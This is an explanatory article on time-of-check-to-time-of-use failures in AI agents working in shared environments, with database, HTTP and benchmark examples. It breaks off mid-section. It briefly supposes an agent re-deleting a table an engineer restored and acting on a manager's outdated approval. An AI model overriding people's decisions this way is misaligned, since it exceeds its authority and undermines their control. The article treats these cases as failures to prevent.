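# Re-checking assumptions before an agent acts, when people change a shared environment

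## What goes wrong when something changes between an agent's check and its action?

An *agent* is a program that observes an environment, chooses actions and carries them out with tools. In the agents discussed here, a language model usually chooses the actions, and the tools let it edit files, click through web pages, run commands or operate equipment. The agent is seldom the only one making changes. Colleagues save files in the same folder, customers change their orders, and other programs write to the same database. A *shared environment* consists of the files, records, pages or equipment that both the agent and at least one other actor can change. Something there may change between the agent's check and its action, and the action can then do damage even if the agent's reasoning was sound.

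Security researchers call this pattern "time of check to time of use", or TOCTOU. Bishop and Dilger (1996), in *Checking for Race Conditions in File Accesses*, described it as a flaw where a program checks some characteristic of an object and then acts as if it still held when it does not. They credit two 1970s research projects, Program Analysis and RISOS (Research Into Secure Operating Systems), with describing the flaw earlier.

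### The loop and its gap

An agent works in a loop. It takes an observation, such as a screenshot, the text of a file or the result of a database query. The language model receives the observation and the task, then outputs some reasoning and an action. A surrounding program performs the action, often waits for a fixed delay, and takes the next observation. The *check* is when the agent observes something it relies on, the *use* is when it later acts on it, and the *gap* is the time between them, during which the environment can change.

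Ordinary programs also have a gap between check and action. In the standard example from Bishop and Dilger, it lies between two consecutive requests to the operating system in the code. With a language model, the gap lasts seconds. *Atomicity for Agents* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) puts a single reasoning step at 5 to 15 seconds for a web-browsing agent. *Don't Sleep, Keep Watch* (Su, Shao and colleagues, 2026) cites other groups' measurements of the time from observation to execution, which averages 6.51 seconds on OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop computer tasks, and ranges from 4.18 to 15.43 seconds on Android phones.

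People can act several times while an agent is deciding what to do. *Realtime-Bench* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) contains 50 games and web tasks in which the environment keeps changing while the model generates its answer. In the games, human players acted every 0.87 seconds on average and the agents every 2.9 to 11.1 seconds, so a person could make roughly three to thirteen moves between two moves of an agent. Office work is slower than a game, so the ratio there is probably smaller. In the benchmark, Claude Opus 5 at high reasoning effort completed 70 percent of the tasks when the environment paused during its reasoning, and 14 percent when the environment kept running.

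Those seconds cover one turn of the loop. If an agent relies on something it read many turns earlier, the gap can grow to minutes or longer. Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, examined 66 realistic user tasks and found that in 56 of them, one tool call reads a mailbox or a calendar and a later call assumes that nothing there has changed. The share is high partly because they had already excluded tasks that need only one call, where this pattern cannot arise.

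A gap between check and action is dangerous only if somebody else can upset the program's assumptions during it. Bishop and Dilger call the existence of the gap the "programming condition" and the possibility of interference the "environmental condition". A program whose files sit in a directory that no one else can alter meets only the first condition. In a shared environment, somebody else can always make changes, and the agent usually cannot make them wait. Jiang and colleagues point out that a browser treats an agent as just another source of clicks and keystrokes, and has no standard way to freeze a page while an outside program computes its next action.

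### Three minutes in a database

Suppose someone asks an agent to free storage space by deleting database tables that nobody needs. At 10:00 the agent finds no recent activity on one table and concludes that it is unused. At 10:02 an engineer starts using the table for a new sales report. At 10:03 the agent deletes the table, and the report breaks.

The check happens at 10:00 and the use (the agent's deletion) at 10:03, leaving a three-minute gap. From 10:02 the agent's information is *stale*, meaning it was true when the agent observed it but no longer is. If the agent had misread the activity log at 10:00, its information would have been mistaken rather than stale, because the error would not have come from a change in the environment. Su and colleagues also distinguish a related fault, premature observation, in which the agent looks at a page before it has finished loading and mistakes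 a temporary state for the final one.

A *precondition* is a fact that must hold at the moment of action for the action to be right. In this example, the precondition is that nothing depends on the table. The *read set* is everything the agent observed and relied on in choosing the action, which here means the activity log and perhaps a list of scheduled reports or a note in the documentation. The agent changes only the table, but its read set is larger than that, and which safeguards work depends on this difference.

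A *version check* tests, at the moment of writing, whether an item still has the version the writer last read. The engineer's report only reads from the table, so the table has the same version at 10:03 as at 10:00, and a version check on the table alone would allow the deletion. A version check on the list of scheduled reports would have caught the change if the agent had read the list and the list carried a version. *Re-verification* means observing the preconditions again just before acting. At 10:03 the agent would look up the activity again, find the new report and stop. This still leaves a short gap between the second look and the deletion (about 0.13 seconds in the browser safeguard that Jiang and colleagues built). File systems and databases have stricter methods for closing that gap.

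### A formal condition, and a case outside it

Jiang and colleagues write the failure down in symbols. Let s_c be the state of the web page at the check and s_u its state at the use. Let Bind(a, s) be the concrete element or value that an action a refers to in state s. An agent is vulnerable when

s_c ≠ s_u and Bind(a, s_c) ≠ Bind(a, s_u).

In words, the page has changed, and the same action now refers to something different. The second condition is the important one. It implies the first, because Bind depends only on the action and the state, so its result can differ only if the state has changed. The first condition alone is not enough to identify a problem, because the state of a live page changes all the time.

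Their opening example fits the condition exactly. An agent looks at the Forbes homepage and decides to click on a spot that opens an article. While the model is working, an advertisement loads and covers part of that area. The agent then clicks the coordinates it chose when it checked the page, but the advertisement is now there instead of the article.

The database table example does not meet the condition. The action is "delete this table", and the name refers to the same table at 10:00 and at 10:03. The deletion is still plainly wrong, because the state has changed and the reason for deleting the table no longer holds.

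The same paper's benchmark contains similar cases. In one, the agent is told to buy a ticket if it costs no more than $600, and the price refreshes from $500 to $700 while the purchase button stays where it was. The definition of Bind allows "element or value", so the condition can still cover this case if the displayed price counts as part of what the action refers to. That reading is harder to apply in another case, where the agent should buy a stock if its price is rising and the price falls just before the purchase, because a click on a button does not naturally refer to a trend. Jiang and colleagues describe such cases as ones where the target stays the same while its meaning or validity changes, which is more than their formula covers.

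A definition from Su and colleagues takes in both kinds. They let v(a, s) equal 1 if action a is valid on screen s and 0 if it is not, and call an action stale when

v(a, o) > v(a, s_u),

where o is the screen the agent observed at the check. The action was valid then and is invalid now. For the table, v is 1 at 10:00 and 0 at 10:03, whatever the name refers to. In the vocabulary above, v is 1 exactly when every precondition holds.

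Under the wider definition, the hard part is defining v, because someone still has to say what makes an action valid, and no program can simply read that off a screen. Su and colleagues' system estimates validity by using a small model to check whether the element the agent is about to click is still present and uncovered, and whether a dialog has appeared. These checks are again mostly about the target, so they would miss a price that has changed beside an unmoved button.

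### Lost update, wrong target, obsolete reason

Three kinds of harm can follow from acting on stale information, and small variations on the database example produce each of them.

| What the engineer does at 10:02 | What the agent does at 10:03 | Same target as at the check? | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edits the table's settings | Saves its own copy of the settings from 10:00, with one line altered | Yes | Lost update |
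| Moves the old table away and creates a new one under its name | Deletes the table with that name | No | Wrong target |
| Builds a report on the table | Deletes the table | Yes | Obsolete reason |
| Builds a report on a different table | Deletes the unused table | Yes | None |

A *lost update* happens when one actor, writing from an older copy, erases another actor's change. In October 2025, old state overwrote newer state at Amazon's cloud business, with no language model involved. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, several copies of an automated program maintained the records that translate a database service's name into network addresses. Before applying a plan for these records, each copy checked once that its plan was newer than the last one applied. One copy then ran into unusually long delays. Meanwhile, another copy applied a much newer plan,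 which the delayed copy then overwrote with its old one. A clean-up routine deleted the old plan as out of date, which removed every address for the regional service. The failure began at 11:48 p.m., and the records were not complete again until 2:25 a.m., after operators intervened manually. The software's speed did not prevent the failure, because a single check at the start becomes less reliable as time passes.

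In a *wrong target* failure, the agent performs the intended action on the wrong thing. In Bishop and Dilger's classic example, a program with full system privileges has to write to a user's file. It checks whether the user may write to the file named /tmp/X, and then opens /tmp/X. Between the two steps, an attacker removes the file and gives its name to the system's password file, so the program opens the same name it checked but writes to the wrong file. This is a *silent substitution*, in which the thing acted on, or the command in force, is no longer the one that somebody checked or approved, and nobody learns of it.

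Bishop and Dilger note that an object can change in two ways during the interval: its name can be linked to a different object, or the object itself can be altered. An *obsolete reason* can arise without either change. The report at 10:02 changes how the table relates to the rest of the company, but not the table's name or contents.

The distinction matters because fixing one harm can leave another in place. Jiang and colleagues tested ten browser agents. Those that selected page elements by identifier rather than screen position mostly avoided acting on the wrong target, but all ten acted on outdated prices and stock levels.

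### Relevant and harmless changes

A change is relevant only if it makes a precondition of the pending action false. Other changes, such as a ticking clock, a rotating advertisement or a colleague's edit to an unrelated file, are harmless, and an agent that stopped for all of them would never act in a busy environment. Su and colleagues point out that a needless interruption throws away reasoning the model has already finished, while a missed relevant change lets the agent act on outdated assumptions.

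When an agent works with files, the set of files it has read is a workable approximation of what its action depends on. *Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management* (2026) is based on the observation that an agent can produce a correct edit without a frozen copy of the whole workspace, as long as the files it has read don't change while it reasons. *TomasuLLM* (2026) applies the same idea in a system that runs an agent's probable next steps ahead of time. The system records the version of every file such a step has read and compares those versions with the current ones before the result takes effect. If any differ, it discards the result and runs the step again.

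The approximation can force the work to start over when no precondition has failed. For example, correcting a typo in a comment changes the file's version. The approximation can also miss a failed precondition if that precondition requires something to be absent, as "nothing depends on this table" does. The engineer's report did not exist at 10:00, so the agent could not have read it and has no earlier version to compare. The agent can detect the change only by checking something that records new reports, such as the list of them.

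Screens are harder to check for changes than files because pixels have no version numbers. Jiang and colleagues' safeguard watches for changes in a page's structure, text and layout, and tries to ignore cosmetic ones such as a new background colour. They concede that routine advertisement refreshes can still trigger it and stop actions that would have been fine.

### When the other actor is a person

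Much of this research treats the other actor as a web page or an attacker. Jiang and colleagues assume an adversary who controls a website and schedules its updates to fall between the agent's check and its action, and Lilienthal and Hong refer to an adversary or an external process. Even an agent that detects attackers' and colleagues' changes equally well has to respond to them differently, because it should block an attacker's change but may have good reason to abandon its plan after a colleague's.

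One difference is that a person's change can be evidence of what the person wants, whereas a refreshed price shows only a new price. If an engineer builds a report on a table, that is evidence that at least one person wants the table kept, which matters for next month's clean-up as well as today's. Even an edit that leaves every precondition true can be evidence of this kind. If the engineer had only corrected the spelling in the table's description, the table would still have been unused, but somebody would evidently have been looking after it. The evidence can mislead, because the engineer may have been running a quick test or may have opened the wrong table.

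People also often make changes without telling the agent. *When Agent Context Goes Stale* (2026) reproduces this with a small shop project in which orders above a set amount ship free. The agent reads that the threshold is 100. Someone then lowers it to 50 without the agent seeing the change or being told about it. The agent answers no when asked whether an order of 60 ships free. Nothing in its record contradicts the old figure, so it would have to reread the file to discover the change.

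Some tools do warn the agent about changes. The file editor in *Orchestral AI* (2026), a framework for building agents, is meant for people and agents editing at the same time, and it warns the model if a file has changed since the model last read it. The warning includes the file's location, when the model last read it, when it was last modified, and advice to reread the file and retry the edit. It doesn't identify who made the change. The advice is good when the person's change is unrelated to the edit, but poor when the person has just deliberately removed what the edit would put back.

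In that second outcome, called *re-imposing*, the agent overwrites someone else's change with the state it had earlier intended. In the database example, the engineer restores the table from a backup at 10:05, and at 10:06 the agent finds the table, which its plan lists as deleted, and deletes it again. Unlike a lost update, which comes from working with an old copy, re-imposing can happen even when the agent can see the person's change.

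Finally, the person may have authority over the agent. If the engineer is responsible for the database or supervises the agent, the change at 10:02 may be a decision that the agent has no right to reverse. People also exercise authority over the agent through approvals. Suppose a manager approved the deletion at 10:01 because the agent said the table was unused. By 10:02 the table is in use, so an agent that goes ahead at 10:03 is treating permission to remove an unused table as permission to remove a live one. This situation calls for *re-assertion*, which means giving a command, an approval or a stated assumption again after a person has intervened, rather than letting the old one stand. Re-verification is not enough, because the agent can check the table again by itself, but only the manager, or someone with the same authority, can renew the approval.

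## How do file systems and databases stop a program from acting on an outdated check?

Checking again just before acting shortens the gap between check and use, but a change can still happen in that gap. Operating systems and databases have served many users at once for decades, and programmers have developed stricter methods for them. A program can keep a reference to the exact object it checked, or have the system that performs the action also do the check. It can also make everyone else wait, or let everyone go ahead and test for conflicts at the end. No single method prevents all three of lost updates, wrong targets and obsolete reasons.

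### Holding the object instead of its name

The attack in Bishop and Dilger's example works because a file path such as /tmp/X is only a name, and the operating system looks it up again every time a program uses it.

A program can avoid this by opening the file before checking it, rather than after. It looks the name up once, when it opens the file, and receives a *file handle*, a number that stands for the open file. It then uses the handle to ask the operating system about the file, for instance who owns it, and to do all its reading and writing. If someone renames the file or gives its name to another one, the handle still leads to the original.

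The same idea works for database tables. In the earlier example, an engineer moved the old table away and created a new one under its name. If the database let the agent delete a table by its permanent internal identifier, the agent would remove the old table it had examined and leave the new one alone.

A stable reference only prevents a program from acting on the wrong target. Other programs can still change the file's contents, and the reason for the action can still stop applying. Many text editors also save a person's edits by writing a new file and giving it the old file's name. A program that opened the file before the save still holds the old version, which no longer has a name, so its writes succeed but nobody sees them. When people edit the same files, the right target is often whatever the path refers to now, so the program has to reopen the path and compare the contents with what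 it read before.

### Making the check part of the action

Suppose two programs each try to create a file called summary.txt if it does not already exist. If each checks for the file and then creates it in a separate step, both may find the name free, and one may overwrite the other's work. Operating systems offer *exclusive creation*, a single request that creates the file or fails if the name is taken. The check and the creation are one indivisible, or *atomic*, operation, so one program succeeds and the other receives an error. *HTTP Semantics* (Fielding, 2022), the standard for messages between web clients and servers, describes an equivalent for web resources. A client adds the line "If-None-Match: *" to a request, and the server refuses to write if anything already exists at that address.

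Atomic operations also fix the permission check in Bishop and Dilger's example. The privileged program can temporarily take on the user's identity and open the file. The operating system then checks the user's permission as part of opening it, so the program doesn't need a separate check that could become outdated.

*Compare-and-swap* extends the idea to changing a value. The caller supplies the value it expects to find and the value it wants to write, and the system writes the new value only if the current one matches what the caller expected. Suppose a stock record stands at 10 and two programs each sell one item. Both read 10 and calculate 9. With ordinary writes, both store 9 and one sale goes unrecorded. With compare-and-swap, one program's request ("if the value is 10, make it 9") succeeds. The other's identical request fails because the value is now 9, so that program reads the value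 again and tries to change 9 to 8. This works whether the calculation takes a microsecond or a minute, because the system compares the values at the moment of writing.

The condition can also be the assumption the action depends on. In Jiang and colleagues' ticket example, the seller could accept an order to buy at $600 or less and compare the price at the moment of sale, as stock exchanges do with limit orders. This works only if the service offers such an operation and can test the condition. PostgreSQL, a widely used database, by default blocks the deletion of a table that a stored view depends on, but it has no record of an outside program that uses the table for a sales report every Monday.

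### Locks, leases and fencing tokens

A *lock* gives one program the sole right to change something for a while. The program acquires the lock, reads, decides, writes and releases the lock. There is still a gap between check and use, but no other program can change the locked item during that gap.

Locks make everyone else wait. *On Optimistic Methods for Concurrency Control* (Kung and Robinson, 1981) lists the drawbacks for databases. Even a program that only reads data generally has to lock it so that nobody changes it during the read. Two programs can also *deadlock*, each holding something the other is waiting for. Most of the waiting may be unnecessary. If two processes each work on one of n equally popular objects at a time, they need a lock only about once in every n transactions. When an agent holds the lock, colleagues who want the record also have to wait while the model reasons.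 Many file locks on Unix-like systems are also only advisory. They restrain only programs that request the lock, so an editor that doesn't request it can still change the file.

A program that crashes while holding a lock would block other programs indefinitely. Lock services therefore usually grant a *lease*, a lock that expires after a set time. Kleppmann (2016), in *How to do distributed locking*, showed how this expiry can again let a program act on an outdated check. A program acquires a lease and then stalls, for example because its runtime pauses it to reclaim unused memory. Meanwhile, the lease expires and another program acquires the lock. The stalled program then resumes and writes as though it still held the lock.

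Testing the lease just before writing does not help, because the program can stall between the test and the write. According to the project notes of etcd, a data store that other programs use for locking, leases rely on the physical clocks of both the lock service and the client, so a lease can also expire while its holder still treats it as valid.

The remedy is a *fencing token*, a number that rises each time the lock service grants the lock. BEE's *Distributed Locking*, an online reference article, summarises Kleppmann's proposal with tokens 33 and 34:

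1. Program A acquires the lock with token 33 and stalls.
2. A's lease expires, and program B acquires the lock with token 34.
3. B writes to the store and includes its token. The store records 34 as the highest token it has accepted.
4. A wakes up and sends its write with token 33. The store rejects it, because 33 is lower than 34.

The store has to make this comparison because A's late write never passes through the lock service, and A still operates as if it holds the lock.

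The timing of step 3 matters too. If A's write arrives after B has acquired the lock but before the store has received token 34, the store accepts it. If B has already read the old contents, B's write will then erase A's. To avoid this, each client can pass its token to the store as soon as it has the lock, as described in the documentation of Hazelcast, a data platform with fenced locks.

Fencing tokens order the holders of a lock. A person who edits the record directly has no token, so the protection covers direct edits only if the store rejects every write without one.

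### Going ahead and validating at the end

Kung and Robinson proposed the opposite approach, *optimistic concurrency control*. Programs take no locks and proceed as if nobody will interfere. The system checks for interference afterwards and, if it finds any, makes the program start again. Each *transaction*, a group of reads and writes that belong together, passes through up to three phases.

- **Read.** The transaction reads whatever it likes. It makes its changes on private copies that no other transaction can see. The system keeps a list of everything the transaction has read (its read set) and everything it intends to change (its write set).
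- **Validate.** The system looks at the transactions that finished in the meantime and tests whether any of them wrote something that this one had read.
- **Write.** If the test finds no conflict, the system replaces the shared versions with the private copies. Otherwise it discards the copies and the transaction begins again.

The test uses a counter that rises by one with each successful write phase. Let *start* be the counter's value when the transaction began and *finish* its value at validation. Let R be the transaction's read set and W_t the write set of transaction number t. In the simpler of the two versions in the paper, the transaction is valid if

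W_t ∩ R = ∅ for every t with start < t ≤ finish.

Validation checks that no other transaction that finished during the gap changed anything this one had read. Validation and writing both run in a *critical section*, a stretch of code that only one transaction can execute at a time, so no other transaction can make changes between the two steps.

The aim is *serial equivalence*: the result must be one that the same transactions could have produced by running one after another in some order. If T_1 to T_n are the transactions and d is the state of the database, there must be an ordering π such that

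d_final = T_π(n) ∘ … ∘ T_π(2) ∘ T_π(1) (d_initial).

If each transaction, run alone, leaves the data in a valid state, then any run equivalent to executing the transactions one at a time does too, so nobody has to check every way their steps might interleave.

This test can catch an outdated reason for acting, which a version check on the target alone would miss. Suppose an agent wants to delete an unused table. Its transaction starts when the counter is at 40, and it reads the activity log and the list of scheduled reports. The engineer then adds a report to the list in transaction 41. When the agent's transaction reaches validation, the deletion fails because W_41 and R both contain the list of reports, even though nobody has touched the table.

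The test catches even a report created after the agent looked. This works because, in Kung and Robinson's model, a transaction can reach an object only by following pointers from objects it can already reach, so adding an object that others can find means changing an existing object, in this case the list.

Kung and Robinson also treat returning an answer as equivalent to a write, and require the system to validate it. By that standard, an agent that tells a customer whether an order ships free should check the free-shipping threshold when it answers, even though answering changes nothing.

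The method works well when conflicts are rare. For two insertions into a tree-structured index with 10,000 pages at its lowest level, Kung and Robinson calculated that the probability of one forcing the other to restart was less than 0.0007. They assumed that long read phases would be very rare. The system can store only so many old write sets, and a transaction automatically fails validation if it runs so long that the ones it needs are gone. A transaction may also fail repeatedly, which they call starvation. Their remedy is to rerun it with the whole database locked against other writers.

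An agent fits these assumptions poorly because its read phase includes the model's reasoning. A longer phase leaves more time for conflicts, and a restart discards the reasoning. Locking the entire database while the model runs would seldom be acceptable. Restarting is harmless only if the changes stay private until the end. If the agent sent an email halfway through, discarding its copies of the data will not recall it.

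### A version check over the web

Web services can use a smaller form of the same idea, which validates a single resource. When a client fetches the resource, the server includes an *entity tag*, or ETag, a label for that particular version. The client returns the label with its update in a line called If-Match. Take the case in which an agent changes one line in a table's settings while an engineer edits another. At 10:00 the agent sends

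```
GET /tables/orders/settings HTTP/1.1
Host: db.example.com
```

and the server replies

```
HTTP/1.1 200 OK
Content-Type: application/json
ETag: "v7"

{"keep_days": 90, "owner": "sales"}
```

At 10:02 the engineer changes the owner to "finance", and the version becomes "v8". At 10:03 the agent tries to shorten the storage period to 30 days:

```
PUT /tables/orders/settings HTTP/1.1
Host: db.example.com
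Content-Type: application/json
If-Match: "v7"

{"keep_days": 30, "owner": "sales"}
```

The tags differ, so the server leaves the settings alone and answers

```
HTTP/1.1 412 Precondition Failed
```

Without the If-Match line, the request would have changed the owner back to "sales". According to the *If-Match* page on the reference site http.dev, a client that receives a 412 should fetch the resource again, apply its change to the current version, and submit the result with the new tag. Here the agent should send 30 days with "finance" as the owner, tagged "v8". If it fetched only the new tag and resent its old text, the server would accept the request and the engineer's change would be lost. The web page *412 Precondition Failed* explains that a client can save a request by asking the server to include the current version with the refusal.

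All of this depends on the client including the tag. Nottingham and Fielding (2012), in *Additional HTTP Status Codes*, introduced a reply for clients that leave it out:

```
HTTP/1.1 428 Precondition Required
Content-Type: text/plain

Please send the ETag you last read in an If-Match line.
```

A 412 means that the client's version is out of date, and a 428 means that the client didn't send a version. MDN's *428 Precondition Required*, a page on a reference site for web developers, gives an example in which the server requires a condition on every update to a certain kind of document. For an agent, requiring the condition is more dependable than leaving it optional, because the check no longer depends on the model or its tools requesting it.

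However, Nottingham and Fielding warn that clients cannot rely on servers to use the 428 reply. Servers may also ignore If-Match. Under Fielding's standard, a server "MUST" evaluate the condition, but Thomson (2025) explained on the mailing list of the group that maintains the standard that this carries an implicit "if you choose to support this condition". An agent could therefore send a correct If-Match line, receive a success message and still overwrite a colleague's work.

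Fielding's standard contains two more traps. First, a server may report success despite a mismatch if the requested change appears to have been made already. In the stock example, both programs ask to store 9. The server could tell the slower one that its update had succeeded, and one sale would be missing from the count. For such records, Fielding advises servers to send a 412 on every mismatch. The second trap involves servers without entity tags. A client can ask such a server to apply an update only if nobody has modified the resource since a given time. These times are in whole seconds, so two edits within the same second look like one.

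### When the version matches and the action is still wrong

A check that compares values can miss a change that someone has since reversed. Imagine an agent that may wipe a server's disk if the server's status is "idle". It reads "idle" at 10:00 and sees that the disk holds nothing of value. At 10:01 an engineer sets the status to "busy", copies files onto the disk, and sets the status back to "idle". At 10:03 the agent asks to change the status to "wiping" if it is still "idle". The status matches, so the agent erases the engineer's files. Programmers call this the ABA problem, after a value that goes from A to B and back to A.

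The usual fix is to compare a version number that increases with every change. The engineer's two changes would have moved it from 12 to 14, and a request conditional on version 12 would have failed. An entity tag gives the same protection if the server generates it from a counter, but not if the server computes it from the contents, because restoring the old contents would also restore the old tag.

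Checking a date or a counter can fail after someone restores a backup. Fielding notes that modification dates can appear to go backwards when someone restores a resource from an archive. A write allowed "only if unmodified since 10:00" will succeed if the restored date is earlier than that, even though the contents have changed. A counter stored inside the record also returns to its earlier value, and may later reach the same number with different contents.

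*Write skew* is harder to prevent, because every record a program changes still has the version the program expected. Suppose a hospital requires at least one doctor on call. Ana and Ben are both on call and feel ill, and each uses a program that signs its user off if another doctor is still on call.

| Time | What happens | Ana's record | Ben's record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | Ana's program reads both records | on call, version 3 | on call, version 8 |
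| 10:01 | Ben's program reads both records | on call, version 3 | on call, version 8 |
| 10:02 | Ana's program signs her off, provided her record is still version 3 | off, version 4 | on call, version 8 |
| 10:03 | Ben's program signs him off, provided his record is still version 8 | off, version 4 | off, version 9 |

Both version checks pass, and nobody is on call. No update was lost and neither program wrote to the wrong record, but if the programs had run one after the other, the second would have found only one doctor on call and stopped. Databases can also allow this outcome under *snapshot isolation*, a common setting in which each transaction reads from a frozen copy of the data. The database rejects a transaction only if another transaction has changed a record that it also tries to change.

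Kung and Robinson's test catches write skew, though they do not discuss it by name. Ana's transaction has both records in its read set and only her own in its write set. It passes validation first and writes its change. Ben's transaction then fails validation because Ana's record is in her transaction's write set and in his transaction's read set. His transaction starts again, finds one doctor on call and leaves him on duty.

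So the whole read set may need to be validated, including data the program never meant to change. An ordinary If-Match header cannot do this because it covers only the resource that the request addresses. One workaround is to store the entire roster as a single resource with one version. Ben's request would then fail with a 412, but a sign-off would also fail if a third doctor happened to update a phone number at the same time.

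*HTTP Profile for Conditional Updates to Shared Resource State (Agentic State Transfer)* (Jurkovikj, 2026) proposes rules for choosing what a version should cover when people and automated clients edit the same data. It is one person's draft, not a standard. Under its rules, the version must cover all state whose change could invalidate the client's intended update, including state that affects whether the client is allowed to make it. Everything that can change the data must respect the check, including background workers, scheduled jobs and administrators' interfaces, since a single maintenance script that bypasses it is enough to undo the guarantee.

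Even these rules assume that one system holds everything the client relied on. An agent may have based its decision on an email, a web page and a database record, and no critical section covers all three. The database can validate its own record, but the agent can only re-read the email and the web page and accept a short gap before it acts.

### How a stale check took down part of Amazon's cloud

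The outage of October 2025 shows how a system can contain several of these defences and still leave a gap between them. AWS runs a program it calls the DNS Planner, which regularly draws up plans that assign network addresses to its database service, DynamoDB. Three copies of a second program, the DNS Enactor, work independently in separate data centre zones and put the plans into effect. According to the company's own summary, the failure unfolded as follows:

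1. One Enactor picked up a plan and made its single freshness check, then started on a list of endpoints, the addresses at which customers reach the service.
2. It fell behind because it had to retry its update on several endpoints.
3. The Planner meanwhile produced many newer plans. Another Enactor took one of them and moved quickly through the whole list.
4. Having finished, the faster Enactor started a clean-up that deletes plans much older than the one it has just applied.
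5. At about the same moment, the delayed Enactor reached the main regional endpoint and replaced the new plan with its old one. Its check from step 1 was stale by then and did not stop it.
6. The clean-up deleted the old plan, which was now the active one. All addresses for the regional endpoint vanished, and the system was left in a state in which no Enactor could apply a further plan.

The Enactors did update each endpoint in an atomic transaction, so an endpoint always received one consistent plan even if two Enactors wrote at once. But they checked the plan's freshness outside that transaction. If each transaction had also compared the plan's number with that of the plan already in place, as a store does with a fencing token, it would have rejected the old plan in step 5.

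The clean-up was also flawed. It selected plans for deletion by age, on the assumption that old plans were no longer in use, and evidently did not confirm this when it deleted one. Deleting a database table because it was unused three minutes ago is the same mistake.

The outage is good evidence that a check can go stale in a carefully engineered system. Because both Enactors were automated, it doesn't show how software treats a person's edits. The lesson still applies to any plan that one program computes and another carries out later, including a plan that waits for a person's approval.

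Engineers traced the fault to the address records within 50 minutes, but the wider disruption lasted until 2:20 the next afternoon, partly because of leases. The system that manages Amazon's physical servers holds a lease on each one and must use DynamoDB to renew it every few minutes. During the outage the leases began expiring, and a server without a lease could not accept new virtual machines. When DynamoDB came back, so many leases needed renewal at once that they timed out again before the system could finish. Engineers limited incoming requests and restarted some of the managing machines, and by 5:28 a.m. every server had a lease again. AWS switched off the Planner and the Enactors worldwide and promised to fix the race and add protections against incorrect plans before turning them back on.

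## What happens when a page or record changes while an agent is deciding?

A database can validate the records it stores, but mailboxes, calendars and web pages seldom offer an agent anything similar, so it acts on whatever it read last. Rashidi (2026), in *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, surveyed 39 papers on the software layer that carries out agents' decisions and found only two about this flaw. *Mind the Gap* deals with changes between one tool call and a later one, and the study of browser agents by Jiang and colleagues deals with changes during a single turn of the agent's loop.

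### Tasks that could go wrong

Lilienthal and Hong took the 66 tasks in TOCTOU-Bench from AgentDojo, a collection of 97 tasks in simulated banking, chat, travel and office software. They labelled 56 of the 66 by hand as exposed, based on each task's correct sequence of calls.

Nobody changed a mailbox or calendar during the study, and the study did not count errors or harms. "Exposed" means that a badly timed change could cause an error. An agent that reads a calendar and then books a meeting is exposed however often the calendar's owner edits it.

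Lilienthal and Hong test three defences, with GPT-4o as the agent's model. In *prompt rewriting*, a language model rephrases the user's request before the agent plans, for example by asking it to confirm the current state immediately before acting. This reduced the number of exposed plans from 55 to 53 and did not expose any plan that had been safe. They think the effect was small because the requests were so explicit that the agent had little choice of tools. Some tasks also require reading something and then acting on it, and rewording the request cannot change that order.

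Their second defence is a monitor. For every ordered pair of tools, GPT-4o judges from the descriptions whether the first could serve as a check for the second. The monitor then follows the agent's calls, blocking any that would complete a risky pair and alerting the user. It detected 25 percent of the exposed sequences among AgentDojo's correct solutions, but only 14 percent of those in the agent's own plans. It missed so many partly because it had access only to the tools' descriptions, not to the user's request.

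*Tool fusing* combines a risky pair of calls into one tool that makes them in immediate succession. In the chat environment, this cut the average gap from 1.70 to 0.07 seconds, because the model no longer had to read the first result before making the second call. Another user's change can still arrive in those 0.07 seconds, so the fused tool is atomic, as Lilienthal and Hong call it, only if the underlying service treats both requests as one operation. Fusing also works only where ordinary code can get from the first result to the second call. If the agent has to read a complaint and decide whether it deserves a refund, the model must still run between the calls, which restores the gap. The monitor chooses which pairs to fuse, so any pair it misses keeps its full gap.

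With all three defences in place, the share of executed trajectories (the sequences of calls the agent actually made) with the flaw fell from 12 to 8 percent. The 12 percent is hard to reconcile with the hand labels, which marked 55 of 66 plans, or 83 percent, as exposed. The study does not explain the difference, but the 12 percent may come from the monitor's results, since 14 percent of 55 plans is about eight, and eight out of 66 is 12 percent.

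This works only if the monitor raised no false alarms, which its other reported score allows us to check. That score is the area under the curve, or AUC, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. For a detector that answers only yes or no,

AUC = (share of exposed plans flagged + share of safe plans passed) / 2.

The monitor had an AUC of 0.57 and flagged 0.14 of the exposed plans, which implies that it passed 1.00 of the safe plans and raised no false alarms. The drop from 12 to 8 percent therefore probably means that it flagged about five tasks instead of eight, while more than 50 were still exposed according to the hand labels. A task could drop out of the monitor's count by becoming safe, or merely by no longer matching one of its patterns.

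### Layout, values and expiry

A web page can change several times while an agent decides on one click. Jiang and colleagues sort these changes into three kinds, all common on ordinary sites. The layout changes when a cookie notice opens, a banner rotates, or an advertisement loads late and pushes down everything below it. Values change when a shop refreshes its prices or the last item sells. Some steps expire after a certain time, such as entering a one-time login code, even if the page looks the same.

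The DynWeb benchmark has nine purpose-built pages that change on a fixed schedule. The researchers added tasks on five real sites: rotating promotions on eBay and Amazon, a share price on Yahoo Finance, the bitcoin price on CoinMarketCap, and a Google Sheets document that several people were editing. They ran ten popular open-source agents on all 14 cases.

| Kind of change | Built pages | Real sites | Failures of three agents that act on page elements | Failures of the other seven agents |
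|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layout | 3 | 2 | 0 of 5 cases | 5 of 5 cases |
| Values | 4 | 3 | 7 of 7 cases | 7 of 7 cases |
| Expiry | 2 | 0 | 2 of 2 cases | 2 of 2 cases |

Agent-E, WebVoyager and Browser-Use tell the browser to click a particular element, such as a button, which the browser finds by its identifier or its place in the page's structure. If an advertisement pushes the button down, the browser still finds it, and if the button has disappeared, the click usually fails instead of landing on something else. The other seven agents click a position on the screen, whatever is there. One of them, Midscene, can read the page's structure but still clicks on positions, and it failed every layout case. Protection from layout changes therefore depended more on how an agent acted than on how it saw the page.

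Acting on elements doesn't protect against the other two kinds of change. The browser still finds the correct "Buy" button after the ticket price has risen to $700, and it still finds the correct field for a code that has expired.

These results show what happens when a change falls within the gap, but they give little evidence of how often that happens, because the purpose-built pages were timed to change during it. Some cases are also hard to pass. The ticket page doesn't show the new price even after the agent clicks to buy, whereas many real shops show the total again before payment. On Yahoo Finance, the agent fails if it reports a price that has since changed, and the price changes every few seconds. An answer that included the time of the quote would have been true and useful.

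All ten agents failed the Google Sheets case, which is the closest to shared office work. The agent has to enter a value in a cell while other people are editing, and it fails if its entry conflicts with a change made before it submits.

### Checking the page just before the click

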